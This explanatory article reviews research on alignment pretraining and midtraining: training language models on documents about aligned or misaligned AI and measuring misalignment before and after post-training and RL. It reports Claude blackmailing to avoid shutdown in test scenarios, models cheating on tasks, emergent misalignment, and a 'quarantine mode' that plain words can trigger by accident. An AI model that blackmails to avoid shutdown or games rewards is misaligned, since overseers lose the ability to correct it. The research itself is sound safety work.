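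### Results before and after post-training

These are the misalignment scores, in per cent. The last two columns are for the questions that the synthetic documents covered. In the "HHH" column, the model also had a system prompt (an instruction placed before the conversation) telling it that it is a helpful, honest and harmless assistant.

| Model | Covered questions | Textbook questions | After post-training | After post-training, HHH |
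|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45 | 40 | 35 | 34 |
| Filtered | 31 | 22 | 31 | 28 |
| Extra documents on misaligned AI | 51 | 40 | 27 | 21 |
| Extra documents on aligned AI | 9 | 6 | 13 | 9 |

The positive documents had by far the largest effect. They also worked on the textbook questions, so the model had not simply memorised answers, but those questions had the same format as the others and dealt with similar dangers. The team also tried stories about virtuous AI characters, mostly in everyday settings, but these worked much less well. The team acknowledged that the close match between the main documents and the test may explain most of the difference.

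Filtering is the most direct test of whether existing text about AI does harm, and it lowered the score by 14 points. But the blocklist was broad enough to remove any document that mentioned OpenAI or large language models, so the result doesn't show that frightening stories were the cause.

The extra negative documents raised the score by only six points, to about the level of guessing, and made no difference on the textbook questions. They had a much stronger effect when the team added them only after midtraining, in an extra billion tokens of training. That model scored 74%, which is clear evidence that documents about misaligned AI can make a model prefer the misaligned option.

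All the models then received the same post-training on about two million example conversations, followed by roughly 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. The model trained on positive documents kept most of its advantage. The model trained on negative documents throughout ended up better than the unfiltered model, which the simple version of the hypothesis would not predict. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to target in post-training. The harm lasted when the negative documents came at the end, and that model scored 46% after post-training, against 35% for the unfiltered model.

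The team had the resources for only one training run per model, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance. A model can also score well without alignment pretraining. OLMo 2, a similarly sized model from the Allen Institute for AI, scored 17% without a system prompt and 8% with the HHH prompt, although its training differed in many other ways.

Alignment pretraining lowered the average score across seven capability benchmarks from 49% to 45% when the positive documents were included throughout training, and to 47% when they were added late. Scores fell most, by 11 points each, on a school science test and on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning. PIQA offers two options per question, so the new score of 55% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing. But adding the same documents to filtered text caused almost no loss on either test and a larger loss in maths, so part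 of the pattern may be random variation between runs.

### Further training and revisions to the paper

Developers often train a finished model further to improve its skills, which can weaken its safety training. Tice and colleagues tested this by training models on 1.9 million harmless conversations of multiple-choice questions and Python programming. The models' misalignment scores stayed roughly the same as after post-training.

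The later result reversed one of the study's first claims. Tice and colleagues had published an early version on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI alignment research, on 21 December 2025. In that version, harmless training undid the benefits of post-training in the unfiltered model and in the one with extra documents on misaligned AI, but not in the other two. This suggested that post-training only hid a model's earlier tendencies. The team dropped the claim after repeating the test with much more data. They also fixed a flaw in the comparison. In the early version, they had added the positive documents only to filtered text, which made it hard to separate the effect of the documents from the effect of filtering.

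The preprint followed in January 2026, with a revision dated 23 February. The paper was later accepted at ICML 2026, a leading machine learning conference. No public comment on the study has been found that is clearly Tice's own rather than the group's.

The paper also reports a clear negative result on emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as giving dangerous medical advice, makes it misaligned more generally. After such training, the models previously trained on positive documents gave answers as extreme as the other models did.

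### The argument that post-training matters more

One objection to the idea comes from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which AI escapes human control. Some readers had told the group that publishing such stories could help cause the outcome they describe. The group replied in a post titled *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy*, which was online by 2 September 2025, more than three months before Tice and his co-authors released their results. The study used *AI 2027* as one of the sources for its test questions.

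The AI Futures Project called pretraining "a minority influence over the overall alignment of the model". Its main evidence was that Claude mostly behaves like the assistant Anthropic trained it to be, rather than like a robot from science fiction. Even Claude's unwanted habits, such as flattery, seem to come from what post-training rewarded. The group also expected RL on hard problems to take up a growing share of computing, perhaps half by 2026, and to push models to pursue success by any means.

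It did discuss one experiment in which self-fulfilling misalignment appeared. Anthropic researchers had trained Claude on fake documents describing Claude as a model that cheats on its tasks, and it then cheated more. Simple post-training removed most of the effect. The group concluded that self-fulfilling misalignment occurs only if the text is very prominent in training and little is done afterwards to correct it.

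Tice and colleagues' results support part of this argument. Filtering out ordinary text about AI made a difference of 14 points before post-training but only four to six afterwards. This comparison is the most relevant to the worry about published stories, and it suggests that post-training can make up for much of their effect. The lasting benefit came from millions of documents written for the purpose, the kind of prominent text that the AI Futures Project thought could work. The group had written that, if the problem were real, developers could solve it by giving models a million stories about AI behaving well.

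The study is a weak test of the prediction about RL because its post-training included no RL. The example conversations totaled about 4 billion tokens, less than 1% of what the models had already been trained on.

### What happened under reinforcement learning

In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reported a stronger test. Its first author, Tomek Korbak, also advises Geodesic. The researchers started with a model about the size of o4-mini, one of OpenAI's smaller reasoning models, and used 230,000 of Tice and colleagues' documents. They trained one version on documents about aligned AI and another on documents about misaligned AI, while a third skipped this step. They then trained all three to solve maths, coding and reasoning problems, partly through RL, but left out safety training so that it could not mask the documents' effect.

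On the original test questions, the three versions still ranked in the expected order, but the differences were smaller. On seven chat-based tests, the version trained on text about aligned AI and the one trained on text about misaligned AI did about equally well on five, and each did better on one of the other two. On tests where the model worked as an agent, including coding problems it could pass only by cheating, no two versions differed significantly on average.

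Models trained on either set of documents had chat scores as good as or better than those of the model trained on neither. OpenAI suggested that training on text about alignment might help, however the AI in the story behaves. The researchers cautioned that they had used only about 340 million tokens, which may have been too few, and had tried only one type of document. The results are still evidence against the original method, because the tests were closer to how companies train and use models than those in the first study.

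Anthropic had more success with different documents. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested Claude in fictional situations where it could blackmail someone to avoid being shut down. They trained it on documents about its constitution (Anthropic's statement of the character and values Claude should have) and on stories about AI behaving admirably. This cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, even though the stories were not about blackmail. The gains lasted through reinforcement learning.

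The RL in that experiment rewarded harmless behaviour, pushing the model in the same direction as the documents, while OpenAI's rewarded only correct answers to problems. The two results are therefore compatible, because a good starting point may last when later training supports it but fade when later training is about something else. The models and documents also differed, so other explanations are possible. Kutasov and colleagues doubted that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat in RL tasks that encouraged cheating.

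### Have the leading companies adopted it?

Kutasov and colleagues largely confirm Geodesic Research's claim that Anthropic uses alignment pretraining techniques in its products. Anthropic has applied the methods in *Teaching Claude Why*, including training on synthetic documents before RL, to every Claude model released since Opus 4.5. However, it adds these documents after ordinary pretraining, so the practice is closer to midtraining. The documents also describe Claude's own values, whereas those used by Tice and colleagues depict AI systems in general.

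Anthropic can't have taken the idea from the published study, because Opus 4.5, the first model trained this way, was available before the paper. Tice and colleagues used it to write their test questions. The two groups may have shared ideas informally, but there is no public evidence that they did.

Others at Anthropic have continued in the same direction. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents discussing the rules they were meant to follow, then gave them ordinary alignment training. Two models with identical alignment training could end up with different values, depending on which rules they had read about first. This supports Geodesic's broader claim that a model's starting point affects what it learns from later training. But Geodesic refers to companies in the plural, and there is similar public evidence only for Anthropic. OpenAI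 has published only its disappointing experiment, though its researchers said they were still excited about the general approach.

### From pretraining to midtraining

Geodesic now accepts that alignment pretraining is "not a one-size-fits-all solution" for models that go through a company's full post-training, and that others who repeated the work saw the gains weaken. Its current plan is based on the idea that RL can only strengthen behaviour that a model tries. If a model rarely tries to cheat or to please its graders with work that only looks successful, it will seldom be rewarded for it. The team wants to find documents and example answers that make such attempts rarer. It also wants models to be less likely to pick up bad habits when they do try them, and any habits they pick up not to spread to new situations.

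To test this, they are giving large open models different kinds of midtraining and early post-training, then training them with RL on agentic tasks. No results from that comparison have appeared yet.

The first study had already given them a reason to stop pretraining models from scratch, because adding positive documents only at the end of training worked almost as well as adding them throughout. After post-training, the model given half a billion tokens of these documents at the end scored 15%, while the model given 11 times as many throughout training scored 13%. With the HHH prompt, both scored 9%.

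### Confining bad behaviour to a marked mode

O'Brien and colleagues, including Tice, return to emergent misalignment in their September 2026 paper. Developers may have to train a model on data that teaches both useful skills and bad habits, but they want it to keep only the skills. The existing remedy is inoculation prompting. During training, developers instruct the model to behave badly so that it links the bad behaviour to the instruction. They then leave the instruction out when people use the model.

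O'Brien and colleagues tried to create that link in advance. They added a new token to the vocabulary of a 120-billion-parameter Nemotron model to mark a "quarantine" mode. During midtraining, they trained the model on 300 million tokens of documents in which AI systems misbehaved in this mode but were aligned outside it. Because the token was new, the model learned its meaning only from these documents. The team then trained the model to give risky medical, financial and sports advice under a system prompt that put it in quarantine mode, and tested it without that prompt.

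The model gave risky advice 21% of the time, compared with 49% for a model without the special midtraining. On broader tests of misalignment, the rates were 17% and 41%. When the risky advice was also in German or Shakespearean English, the model still picked up the style, so it was using at least some of what it learned in the mode. However, ordinary inoculation prompting prevented risky advice more effectively and did about as well on the broader tests.

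Part of the benefit came from having a special mode at all. Documents in which the mode only made the AI talk about baking or the Golden Gate Bridge also reduced misalignment, though by less. More documents did not always help, as misalignment was higher with 1.8 billion tokens than with 300 million. The team suspects that with so many examples the model learns the bad behaviour better than the rule confining it to the mode.

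They also tested the method under RL by rewarding the model for dangerous advice. Misalignment rose almost to its maximum without any safeguard, but documents covering several kinds of bad behaviour kept it close to zero outside the mode in every run. Inoculation prompting failed in at least one run. This is encouraging for Geodesic's larger question, but the models answered without reasoning first, and a developer would not normally reward dangerous advice directly. When the team also rewarded the model for following formatting instructions, similar instructions in later prompts brought some of the misalignment back. In a related case, *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) found that synthetic documents did not protect models from the emergent misalignment that follows when they learn to cheat for rewards.

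It was also easy to trigger the mode by accident. When O'Brien and colleagues told the finished model in plain English that it was in "quarantine mode", without using the new token, it gave risky advice 51% of the time, about as often as the model that had no special midtraining. The words "sandbox" and "simulation" had a similar but weaker effect, and a developer might well use either in an ordinary system prompt.
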